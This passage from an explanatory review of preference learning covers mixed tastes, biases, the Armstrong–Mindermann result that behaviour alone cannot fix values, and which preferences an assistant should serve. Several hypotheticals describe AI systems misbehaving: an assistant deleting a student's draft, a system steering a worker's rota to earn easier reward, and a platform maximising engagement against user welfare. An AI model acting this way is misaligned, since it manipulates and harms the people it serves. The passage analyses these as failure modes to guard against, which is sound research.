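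For one person, both answers must come while the same ordering is active, as with the follow-up question about a second choice of lunch. Suppose a worker always takes salad at midday and a burger in the evening, and 60% of lunches are at midday. Asked twice during the same lunch, they pick salad both times 60% of the time. If the two answers were independent, the figure would be 36%, so the learner can detect the variation from the 24-point excess. Asked at two randomly chosen lunches, they pick salad both times 36% of the time, and the learner would conclude that their preferences never vary.

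Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which every type of user judges every pair. A simple method can then recover the average reward, but only by using the pairs on which all types agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that one person prefers x to y are e raised to the gap in their rewards. The odds of everyone preferring x, rather than everyone preferring y, are the product of the individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of the gaps. Unanimous answers can therefore be used to calculate the total reward, and hence the average.

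With more than three types, a method that trains the language model directly can reliably find the best policy only if it discards every pair on which the types disagree. To use those pairs, developers have to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results.

In an experiment with the language model Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Learning from unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. The method needs more answers than these figures show, because they simulated each pair's answers repeatedly until all three types agreed. It would be useless for the shift worker, whose midday and evening choices between two dishes never agree.

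### Counting disagreements again

Aouad and colleagues avoid collecting extra information by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every person who likes an option more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. When people choose between two options, the majority then always picks the one with the higher average utility.

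Their *sign estimator* therefore selects the utility function that disagrees with the fewest choices. For pairwise choices, if any utility function is allowed, this is the same as finding the maximum consistent subset. The sign estimator counts every disagreement equally, whereas Bradley–Terry fitting penalises confident mistakes more heavily than near misses. For the nine lunches, the sign estimator returns "salad, pasta, burger" with three disagreements. The exact calculation is NP-hard, as it was for the economists, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that a standard training system can handle.

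They also show that, in a simplified setting, the usual method recovers a weighted average of people's utility functions in which the most decisive people get the least weight. If 70% of people prefer one response by a single point and the other 30% prefer the alternative, the method ranks the majority's choice higher, however large the minority's margin is.

To test the estimator, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities, they calculated a utility function for each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. The estimated and true averages are vectors, so the angle between them measures the error. With 200,000 comparisons, the usual method was off by 63° and disagreed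 with the true average on about 12% of pairs, compared with 41° and about 8% for the sign estimator.

The improvement is more convincing because the simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But an error of 41° is still large, and one language model produced all the preferences.

For one person with two utility functions, symmetry holds only if each is active exactly half the time. It fails for the worker who mildly prefers salad most of the time and strongly prefers burgers the rest. The sign estimator would rank salad first, as Bradley–Terry would, although the burger has the higher average utility. The symmetry assumption fits much better when a person's tastes vary by many small degrees around a typical level.

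### Choosing among three responses

Besides the average preference, a developer may want to know which types of preference exist and how common they are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that pairwise comparisons aren't enough to determine this if each annotator answers only once, even with infinitely many annotators. Suppose half the annotators have some set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite. Every comparison then splits evenly, whatever the tastes are, so the data are the same as if everyone were indifferent.

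A variant of the lunches shows why a third option helps. Two mixtures of orderings both make salad beat pasta, pasta beat the burger, and salad beat the burger two-thirds of the time:

| Mixture | Orderings and their shares | Choices from the full menu |
|---|---|---|
| First | two-thirds "salad, pasta, burger", one-third "burger, pasta, salad" | salad 67%, burger 33% |
| Second | one-third each of "salad, pasta, burger", "salad, burger, pasta" and "pasta, burger, salad" | salad 67%, pasta 33% |

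No number of two-dish menus can distinguish these mixtures, but a few choices from the full menu would.

Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and others. It implies that the whole distribution of tastes is identifiable if each annotator picks a favourite from three or more responses, even without ranking the others. The theorem assumes Boltzmann noise and requires each person's reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. Those features must vary continuously across responses, including responses that are almost identical. The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that unlabelled menu choices can leave preferences undetermined even with perfect frequencies, because that result concerned a fixed list of options and didn't restrict how people could rank them.

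The theorem carries over to one person if each occasion is a fresh draw from that person's tastes and the options on offer don't depend on which taste is active. The shift worker's record breaks the second condition, because the full menu appeared only in the evening. An assistant that chooses what to show based on its guess about the user's mood would break it too.

Another solution is to collect many varied comparisons from the same annotator. If that person's tastes are fixed, each choice frequency gives one equation for the weights on the features, and enough equations determine all the weights. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that realistic reward models have so many features that this would take an enormous number of answers. The approach also fails for a person whose tastes change. If the worker's preferences reversed at exactly half of all lunches, every choice frequency would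 be 50%, and the worker would appear indifferent to everything.

### Sorting answers into types

Modelling a population as a mixture of types predates language models. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller treated a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable and estimated its distribution from a database of partly known utility functions. They assumed the distribution was a mixture of bell curves, each representing a coherent subpopulation.

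Chidambaram and colleagues adapt this approach to language models with a method called EM-DPO. It starts with several copies of a model, one for each supposed type, and repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability that they belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts all of their answers.
2. Retrain each copy on everyone's answers, giving each annotator's answers a weight equal to the probability that they belong to that type.

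They tested it on simulated users with three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each user gave a single answer, choosing from two or three phrases. The table shows how often the best model for each personality correctly predicted that personality's preferences.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
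| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helps with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. But the results are still far below what is possible when the types are known, and the third personality does slightly worse. Types that are identifiable with unlimited data can still be hard to find in practice.

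In a second test, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO predicted their preferences correctly 73.5% of the time on average, compared with 73.0% for one model trained on everyone. Knowing the countries in advance raised accuracy only to 74.0%, so there was little to gain from finding the types.

More types can even make things worse. Aouad and colleagues compared their sign estimator with a similar clustering method, which had the advantage of using data on which answers came from the same person. Two clusters improved on a single Bradley–Terry model, but results got worse with three or five, and the sign estimator beat all of them. Aouad and colleagues suggest that dividing the data left too little for each cluster, or that the algorithm got stuck on a poor solution. The comparison measured only how well each method recovered the average. The sign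 estimator doesn't estimate separate preferences, so a developer who wants those still needs clustering or something like it.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that clusters people by how they weigh a shared set of values, such as safety and comfort. It learns one reward function for each value, on the assumption that everyone roughly agrees on what promotes that value. For each cluster, it learns a *value system*, which is a set of weights on these rewards, and trains a policy. It also collects people's comparisons of new behaviours as it learns.

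To decide how many clusters to use, it minimises

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their cluster's value system predicts correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. Like Liang's method, this method leaves some choices unexplained to keep the account simpler, but it penalises clusters for being too similar instead of adding a fixed penalty for each cluster.

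Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated people in two settings, running it ten times in each. In the first, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at any cost, and they had five value systems among them. The algorithm usually found four clusters, which predicted 96.8% of preferences in new comparisons. An earlier version that didn't ask new questions found two clusters and predicted 91.5%. In the second setting, 28 people judged how a car should drive, and they had 14 different ways of weighing speed of arrival, safety and comfort. The algorithm found four to six clusters and predicted 90.8% of preferences. The clusters therefore predicted these people's choices well, though there were usually fewer clusters than value systems.

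Applying such methods to one person is harder because they must sort occasions instead of people, and each occasion may supply few choices. Each simulated person in this study contributed a hundred comparisons of overall preference to the initial dataset, all based on the same value system, while the shift worker chooses one lunch at a time. To sort shifts, an assistant would need several choices from each, perhaps including a drink and a snack.

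The assumption that everyone agrees on what the values mean is probably safer for one person at different times than for a whole society. The worker's idea of which dishes are healthy and which are comforting is unlikely to change between midday and evening, even if the weights do. Suppose salad scores 2 for health and 0 for comfort, pasta scores 1 for both, and the burger scores 0 for health and 2 for comfort. If the weights add up to 1, putting more weight on health gives the ranking "salad, pasta, burger", and putting more on comfort gives the reverse. No such weights put salad strictly between the other two, so an assistant that knew these scores could rule out the rival explanation of the ten lunches. It would first have to learn the scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned theirs by asking each simulated person separately which behaviour better served each value.

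## Can behaviour alone separate values from biases?

Suppose a canteen lists its dishes alphabetically and one customer always takes the first dish on the list. From burger and pasta they take the burger, and from pasta and salad they take the pasta. These choices satisfy every axiom of consistency, because the first dish on a menu is still first when other dishes are removed. The ordering "burger, pasta, salad" explains all of them, so the Houtman–Maks index is 1. On a long record, the customer would also score higher than nearly every simulated random chooser. But the ordering comes only from the alphabet, and an assistant that treated it as the customer's preferences would keep ordering burgers. If the canteen added artichokes, the customer would start taking those because they came first, and the assistant would conclude that the customer liked them more than burgers.

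A consistent record shows that some stable rule produced the choices, but that rule may not be a preference. The repairs in earlier sections mostly treat choice errors as random noise, which tends to produce contradictions, whereas a systematic bias may produce none.

### When the bias acts more often than the value

Contradictions in the record don't always help either. Suppose the midday board lists salad, then pasta, then burger, and the shift worker takes the first dish available because there is a long queue behind them. In the evening, with no queue, the worker picks what they want. These habits would produce the same ten lunches as before. The maximum consistent subset is still the six midday lunches, but they are now the biased ones, and the analyst discards the four that reflect what the worker wants.

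When a person chooses repeatedly between two options, deletion, swaps and Bradley–Terry fitting all favour the one the person chose more often. They therefore favour the worse option if a bias makes the person choose it more than half the time. The theorem that supports the swaps index excludes this case by assumption. Recording more choices only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. If this person resisted on five days a year, their index would be about 0.99, and the analyst would set aside those five days as mistakes. A textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, describes a smart pantry that records its owner taking Doritos whenever they are there and infers that the owner prefers them. But the owner might prefer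 healthier food and give in to whatever is within reach.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the problem is. They split a person into two parts. A reward function R describes what the person wants, and a *planner* p turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If the policy π is what the person would do in every situation, then

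π = p(R)

A value learner tries to infer R from π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π completely, so it would learn nothing more from watching the person.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The shift worker could therefore love burgers, hate them, or care only about the colour of the tray, because for each of these there is a planner that yields the same lunches.

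Watching an optimal person in many different environments reduces some other ambiguities in reward learning, but not this one, because π already covers every environment. This ambiguity can also lead to very bad outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and others, which implies that whatever a learner with no knowledge of the planner does, under some reward function it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

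Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a similar problem in 2015. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked how to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy" goal inference problem and considered it wide open. Researchers usually choose between models by how accurately they predict behaviour, but accuracy can't show which parts of the behaviour are mistakes that a machine shouldn't imitate.

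Economists who study sequences of decisions have a version of this result. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), work going back to 1993 shows that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, their beliefs about what will happen and how heavily they discount the future. Economists have to make further assumptions about at least some of these to recover the rest.

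### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. A value learner could likewise choose the simplest combination of planner and reward. To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then describe three explanations that fit any behaviour and are very simple, but are useless as accounts of what someone values. Here they are for the shift worker:

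| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agent | 0 for everything | does what the worker does, whatever the reward |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for the dish the worker takes in each situation, 0 for the others | takes the dish with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for the dish the worker takes, 0 for the others | takes the dish with the lowest reward |

An assistant that adopted the first explanation would have no reason to do anything. One that adopted the second would copy the worker exactly, and one that adopted the third would order anything except what the worker orders.

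The argument that simplicity favours these explanations goes as follows:

1. A program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can also generate the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a few extra lines, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A program for the behaviour can be turned into any of the three explanations above with a few extra lines.
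3. The three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation, one that matches our judgements about what the worker wants and where they go wrong, is more complex.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these small operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change the result, at least for the indifferent agent, which takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Penalising only a complex reward or only a complex planner doesn't help either, because each of the three explanations has at least one trivial part.

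Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step but label it a conjecture. They point out that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. They also argue that nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour, despite centuries of trying.

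These are weak grounds for the fourth step. Human behaviour is very complex, so a sensible explanation may also be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. If people's brains contain something like goals and a planner, describing those might be the shortest way to describe what people do. The fourth step needs evidence that a shorter description exists, and the complexity of human biases doesn't provide it.

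However, this objection doesn't affect another part of the argument. Any sensible explanation has a counterpart in which the person's preferences are all reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever the person wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. Even if the true explanation were the simplest, simplicity would give a learner almost no reason to prefer it to its reversed counterpart.

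### The planner behind each method

Every method in the earlier sections infers preferences by assuming a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe revealed preference as the clearest case, since it derives preferences by assuming that people behave rationally. They think this is often an acceptable approximation, but note that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

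The table applies the planners behind the maximum consistent subset and multiple rationales, and two planners with a systematic bias, to the ten lunches.

| Assumed planner | Inferred preference |
|---|---|
| takes the best dish, apart from random lapses (maximum consistent subset) | "salad, pasta, burger" |
| never errs, but follows one ordering at midday and another in the evening (multiple rationales) | "salad, pasta, burger" at midday and the reverse in the evening |
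| chooses freely at midday, but is tired in the evening and takes the first dish on a screen that lists the burger first | "salad, pasta, burger" |
| takes the first dish on the board in the midday queue, but chooses freely in the evening | "burger, pasta, salad" |

The last three planners all explain the ten lunches perfectly, so an assistant cannot use fit or the number of errors to choose between them. It would have the same problem even if it knew the hour of every lunch.

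The assumed planner also determines how much of a person's preferences can be recovered. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers, and compares two assumptions about how they learn.

If the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero over time, an observer can learn which option is best by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much the person values the other options. For example, if someone ends up always watching thrillers, their choices may not show whether they prefer comedies to documentaries. If the person instead settles into Boltzmann choice, where better options are more likely but worse ones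 still occur, an observer can infer the relative values of all the options from how often the person chooses each one.

Both results require that the person eventually acts on what they really value, apart from noise. That is plausible for film genres but much less so for smoking, where people's choices can drift towards something they wish they had never started.

A wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises several results on this. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that assuming Boltzmann choice leads to the right optimal behaviour in the long run only if the person takes the best action most often, a condition the smoker doesn't meet. Hong and others (2023) showed that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error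 in the inferred reward.

### Stating the assumptions openly

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue it. They propose finding a small set of these assumptions and building them into the learner.

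For the alphabet customer, one such assumption might be that people don't care where a dish appears on the menu. The canteen could then shuffle its menus. If the customer still took the first dish every time, they would be choosing by position rather than by food, and the assistant could conclude that the old record showed nothing about which dishes they like. The assistant would still need the assumption to reach this conclusion, because a customer who liked picking the first dish for its own sake would behave in the same way.

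This assumption is hard to dispute, but others are more controversial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose. Some people changed their minds about the gambles after reading an argument for the other side. A designer who states a normative assumption openly allows others to challenge it, but doesn't show that it is right.

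### Writing the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues wrote specific biases into the planner. One was *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. In the simplest version, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.20 and $110 in 31 days about $3.40, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the day comes.

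"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" models agents walking around a small grid, looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. She is *naive*, because she doesn't foresee the temptation. Beth is *sophisticated*, because she foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model infers an agent's preferences, false beliefs, discounting and noise together from its path. If Alice is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop.

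In the key example, the agent went to a donut shop twice and to the cafe once. A learner that kept the largest consistent subset of these choices would discard the trip to the cafe. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, because the agent had taken a long route that made sense as a way to avoid temptation. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe.

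This result shows that many people don't simply go by the most frequent choice, but it doesn't show that people generally agree with the model, because 54% of 50 people can't be distinguished from an even split. Two other experiments support the model's account of temptation, though less strongly when participants lacked context. When 120 people knew that the agent usually went to the cafe and had accurate beliefs, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for each route. Without that information, other participants more often suggested that the agent had different preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a closer donut shop was open.

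These experiments compare the model with people's judgements rather than with a known truth, and Evans and colleagues say future work needs a better standard. The model also makes a normative assumption, that the agent's real preference is the one before discounting. Many people would accept that for cigarettes, but it is less obvious for a donut, since someone may reasonably want to enjoy the present.

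Modelling the wrong bias can be worse than modelling none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite working through the night. A model that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

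A correctly modelled bias can even help an observer infer preferences. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows the person is optimistic can infer their preference from the direction they take.

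### Learning the bias where the goal is known

A learner could avoid guessing at the bias by studying people in tasks where it already knows what they want. In a game with a clear winner, for example, it is fairly safe to assume that the players want to win. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server who gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Once the learner knows the reward, it can use the server's choices as evidence about their beliefs.

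Shah and colleagues tested this idea with simulated agents that moved around small grids to reach rewards. The 12 kinds of agent were an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. One method trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning in 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method, which had no known rewards, started from a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward an optimal planner would get by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 agents.

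| Method | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then adjust | 86.4% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. For the optimal agent, the method that learned from scratch predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, while the one that started from an optimal planner predicted 63.6%. But the first method recovered almost nothing useful about what the agent wanted, so a developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

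Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but using a neural network as the planner reduced the reward. For an optimal agent, an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the learned one. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones on all five biased agents without noise, probably because those agents usually still reached the best square. With some noisy agents, however, the exact planner obtained less than 9%.

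Schwarzer and colleagues have since removed much of this technical difficulty. Their method trains a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and in simulated robot tasks it inferred goals from very poor demonstrations about as well as the demonstrations allowed. They also prove that with enough data, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it sees, provided that people behave the same way in the training examples and in later use.

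The remaining difficulty is getting the labels and meeting that condition. To learn the shift worker's biases, a canteen could pay the worker to pick the dish with the fewest calories and see whether they still took the first one listed. But someone who is careful when money is at stake may not be careful at lunch. People's consistency in an experiment didn't predict their consistency in a supermarket, so biases may not carry over from one setting to another either. For major life choices, such as which career to pursue, nobody has a set of examples with known rewards.

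### Testing people instead of watching them

A learner can also change what happens to a person and see how they respond. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly picks from several options, each with a fixed probability of success. The user updates their beliefs correctly, but from a distorted perception of the results.

In one version, the distortion is always the same. Suppose the worker remembers half of all bad meals as good. A dish that is good 40% of the time then seems good 70% of the time. An unbiased worker in a canteen where the dish is good 70% of the time would behave the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell these workers apart, no matter how many choices are recorded. In their simulations, machine-learning classifiers did no better than chance.

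In the other version, the user has *confirmation bias*, so the more they expect success, the more likely they are to mistake a failure for a success. Such a user can get stuck on a poor option forever. Biechy and colleagues propose making one option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one misreads failures as successes and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which interfered only when users picked the option themselves, took 27 rounds. The same test can miss the fixed distortion entirely.

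Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when we can intervene, because their policy π already includes how the person would respond to every possible test. Intervention works for Biechy and colleagues because they allow only two kinds of planner and know how both learn. They did not test real people, and they point out that 16 failures in a row would drive many users away. They also say that designers should never fabricate outcomes, which rules out the most direct form of the test on anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

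### What people say and regret

The smoker's stated regret is the main reason to think that smoking doesn't reflect their values. Statements like this are useful because they are often biased in different ways from choices. A craving that makes someone light a cigarette may have little effect on what they say about smoking the next morning.

Yet speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. The smoker might mean what they say, or might only be saying what a doctor wants to hear. A learner needs an assumption about when statements are reliable, just as it does for choices. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. Predictive tests don't settle the matter either. Ellis and Huang compared how well choices and written instructions predicted further choices, but if those further choices are biased, the better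 predictor may reflect the person's values less accurately.

Other evidence can show when a choice deserves less weight. *Aggregation* cites studies in which doctors' prescribing changed over the day as they grew tired, so late-afternoon prescriptions may partly reflect fatigue. It suggests modelling fatigue in people who label data for AI systems and asking them how confident they are in each answer. This is easy to do, though the designer still has to assume that tired choices are worse and not just different.

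A learner might also look at how a person makes a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She wants either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She has strong cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. If she calls his bet, she may want the money and be judging by her cards, or she may want to lose and be judging by Bob's confidence. Both calculations lead to the same action, but someone who could read them would know which she wanted. For a human brain, this would require knowing what the relevant activity represents, which is a hard problem of interpretation.

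The easiest way to get more evidence about the shift worker is to ask them afterwards whether they were glad they had the burger, but the timing of the question matters. If the assistant asks at midday, the worker may regret last night's burger because they want salad at midday. If they also regret it when asked on the next late shift, fatigue or the order of the dishes on the screen becomes a more likely explanation for the choice. If they are glad they had the burger whenever they are asked in the evening but regret it whenever they are asked at noon, the regret may come from a conflict between two genuine preferences rather than a bias.

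## If a person has several preferences, which should an assistant serve?

Suppose the assistant has correctly inferred both of the shift worker's orderings. At midday the worker prefers salad to pasta and pasta to a burger, and in the evening the order is reversed. Neither ordering is a mistake, so the assistant still has to decide which one to act on.

### The most common preference or the current one

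One rule is to serve the ordering that explains most of the recorded choices. The midday ordering explains six of the ten lunches, so the assistant would follow it at every hour. Its picks would match all six midday choices and none of the evening ones.

This rule makes most sense when the assistant can't tell which ordering is active and the record is a fair sample of future lunches. But the result depends on which lunches happen to be in the record. Three more evening lunches would put the evening ordering ahead seven to six, and the assistant would start choosing burgers at midday even though the worker's tastes had not changed.

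Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, raise two further objections. First, frequency is ambiguous, because an analyst could count kinds of situation or how often the person meets each kind. Second, people may choose best in a rare situation, for example if it is the only one where they see the information in a form they understand.

If the assistant knows the hour, it can instead serve the worker's preference ordering for the current context. It would choose salad at midday and a burger in the evening, and match all ten lunches. This is hard to improve on for meals the worker orders and eats straight away.

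The rule is incomplete when people choose in advance. Suppose the canteen takes evening orders at noon. If a burger is more satisfying after a long shift, the worker will order one at noon for the evening. If the smell of the grill changes their mind, they may order salad at noon and want to switch in the evening. An assistant can't tell from the ten lunches which case applies, because the worker always ordered just before eating.

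Bernheim and Rangel make a similar distinction. They treat hunger as part of the outcome, so a burger for a hungry person and a burger for someone who has just eaten are different options, and choosing only the first involves no conflict. They call the time of the choice and the wording of the menu *ancillary conditions*, which can affect the choice but are not supposed to matter to an outsider judging the result. To tell the two apart, they ask what would change if someone else made the decision. The worker would still be hungry when eating, but the tempting smell of the grill at the time of ordering would no longer matter.

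*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also considers a system that can influence a person's context. If its reward depends on the current context and adds up over time, the system has an incentive to move people into contexts where rewards are easier to earn. For example, an assistant that managed the worker's rota might assign more late shifts if it could please the worker more reliably with burgers. The paper suggests giving the system no preference between schedules of contexts, so that it tries to do well within each schedule but has no reason to change it. How to build this into large systems remains unclear.

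### Ranking only what the choices agree on

When a person's choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel propose acting only on comparisons that never change. Under their rule, x beats y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

This ranks none of the dishes in the ten lunches. The worker chose pasta over salad in the evening and salad over pasta at midday, so neither beats the other. The other two pairs conflict in the same way.

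The rule is more useful when the orderings partly agree. The colleague from an earlier example ranks "salad, pasta, burger" at midday and "pasta, salad, burger" in the evening. Both orderings put the burger last, so under the rule salad and pasta both rank above it, but neither ranks above the other. An assistant could rule out burgers at any hour when salad or pasta is available, without deciding which ordering matters more.

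Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle, as long as the person can choose from every finite menu. If salad beat pasta, pasta beat the burger and the burger beat salad, the person could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each dish would lose to another.

The rule also never ranks an available option above the one the person chose. Any other rule with this property can rank no pair that this one leaves unranked, because it would have to place x above y even though the person sometimes chose y when x was available.

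If every menu can occur in every context, and the person follows one ordering in each, the rule ranks one option above another exactly when all the orderings do. Its main appeal is that nobody has to decide which ordering is the real one. Its main difficulty is that it gives less guidance the more the orderings disagree. It is also sensitive to mistakes if an assistant applies it to raw choices. If the colleague once took a burger from the full menu by accident, the rule would no longer rank anything above the burger. It is therefore safer to allow for errors first and then apply the rule to the recovered orderings.

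### Deciding which choices count

An analyst can get more rankings by excluding some choices from the *welfare-relevant domain*, the set of choices that count as evidence of what is good for the person.

| Choices that count | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| all ten | none |
| midday only | salad, pasta, burger |
| evening only | burger, pasta, salad |

Either exclusion gives a complete ranking, but the lunch choices give no reason to prefer one over the other. Bernheim and Rangel want a reason that other people can check, and the reason they find most convincing is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors expect traffic from the left, so stepping out isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

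They make a similar argument about addiction. Citing evidence from neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to predict rewards when cues linked to the drug are present. An analyst should therefore disregard choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. Evidence that the worker couldn't read the evening screen would likewise be a good reason to exclude the evening choices, but a liking for different food after a long day would not be.

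The midday choices are consistent with one another, and so are the evening choices, so consistency can't determine which set to trust. Asking the worker doesn't settle it either, because the answer is another choice made at a particular hour. Asking which answer to trust raises the same problem again, and Bernheim and Rangel see no natural place to stop.

### When more use means less welfare

Some models assume from the start that one of the preferences is the real one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a user of an online platform as two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while System 2 thinks ahead. The model measures the user's welfare by System 2's preferences alone.

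The user sees one item after another. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average, and staying for it costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1, which moves on to the next one before system 2 can decide whether to leave. The user can therefore get stuck on the platform after system 2 has had enough. If the user visits, the average session length T and average net utility S are

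T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when only system 1 keeps the user there. System 2 decides whether the user visits, so the user stays away if S would be negative.

The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and makes the content steadily harder to put down.

| p | Average session length | Average utility |
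|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | user stays away | 0 |

A platform that adjusted p to maximize session length would stop at 20 items, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the platform can change only p and the content is worth more to system 2 than its cost. If the platform pushed p any further, its most engaged users would suddenly quit.

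The platform could also reach an average of 20 items per session by making the content interesting for longer, with p = 0 and q = 0.95, which gives a utility of 20. Session length is the same in both cases, so a platform that wants only to make people happy can still make the wrong change.

More engagement can be good for the user, even if it comes from system 1. Suppose content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, so that v = 2 + p. With the other numbers unchanged, utility rises with session length until sessions average about 12 items, then falls, reaching zero at about 30. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host, who can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad but should be more careful with potato chips.

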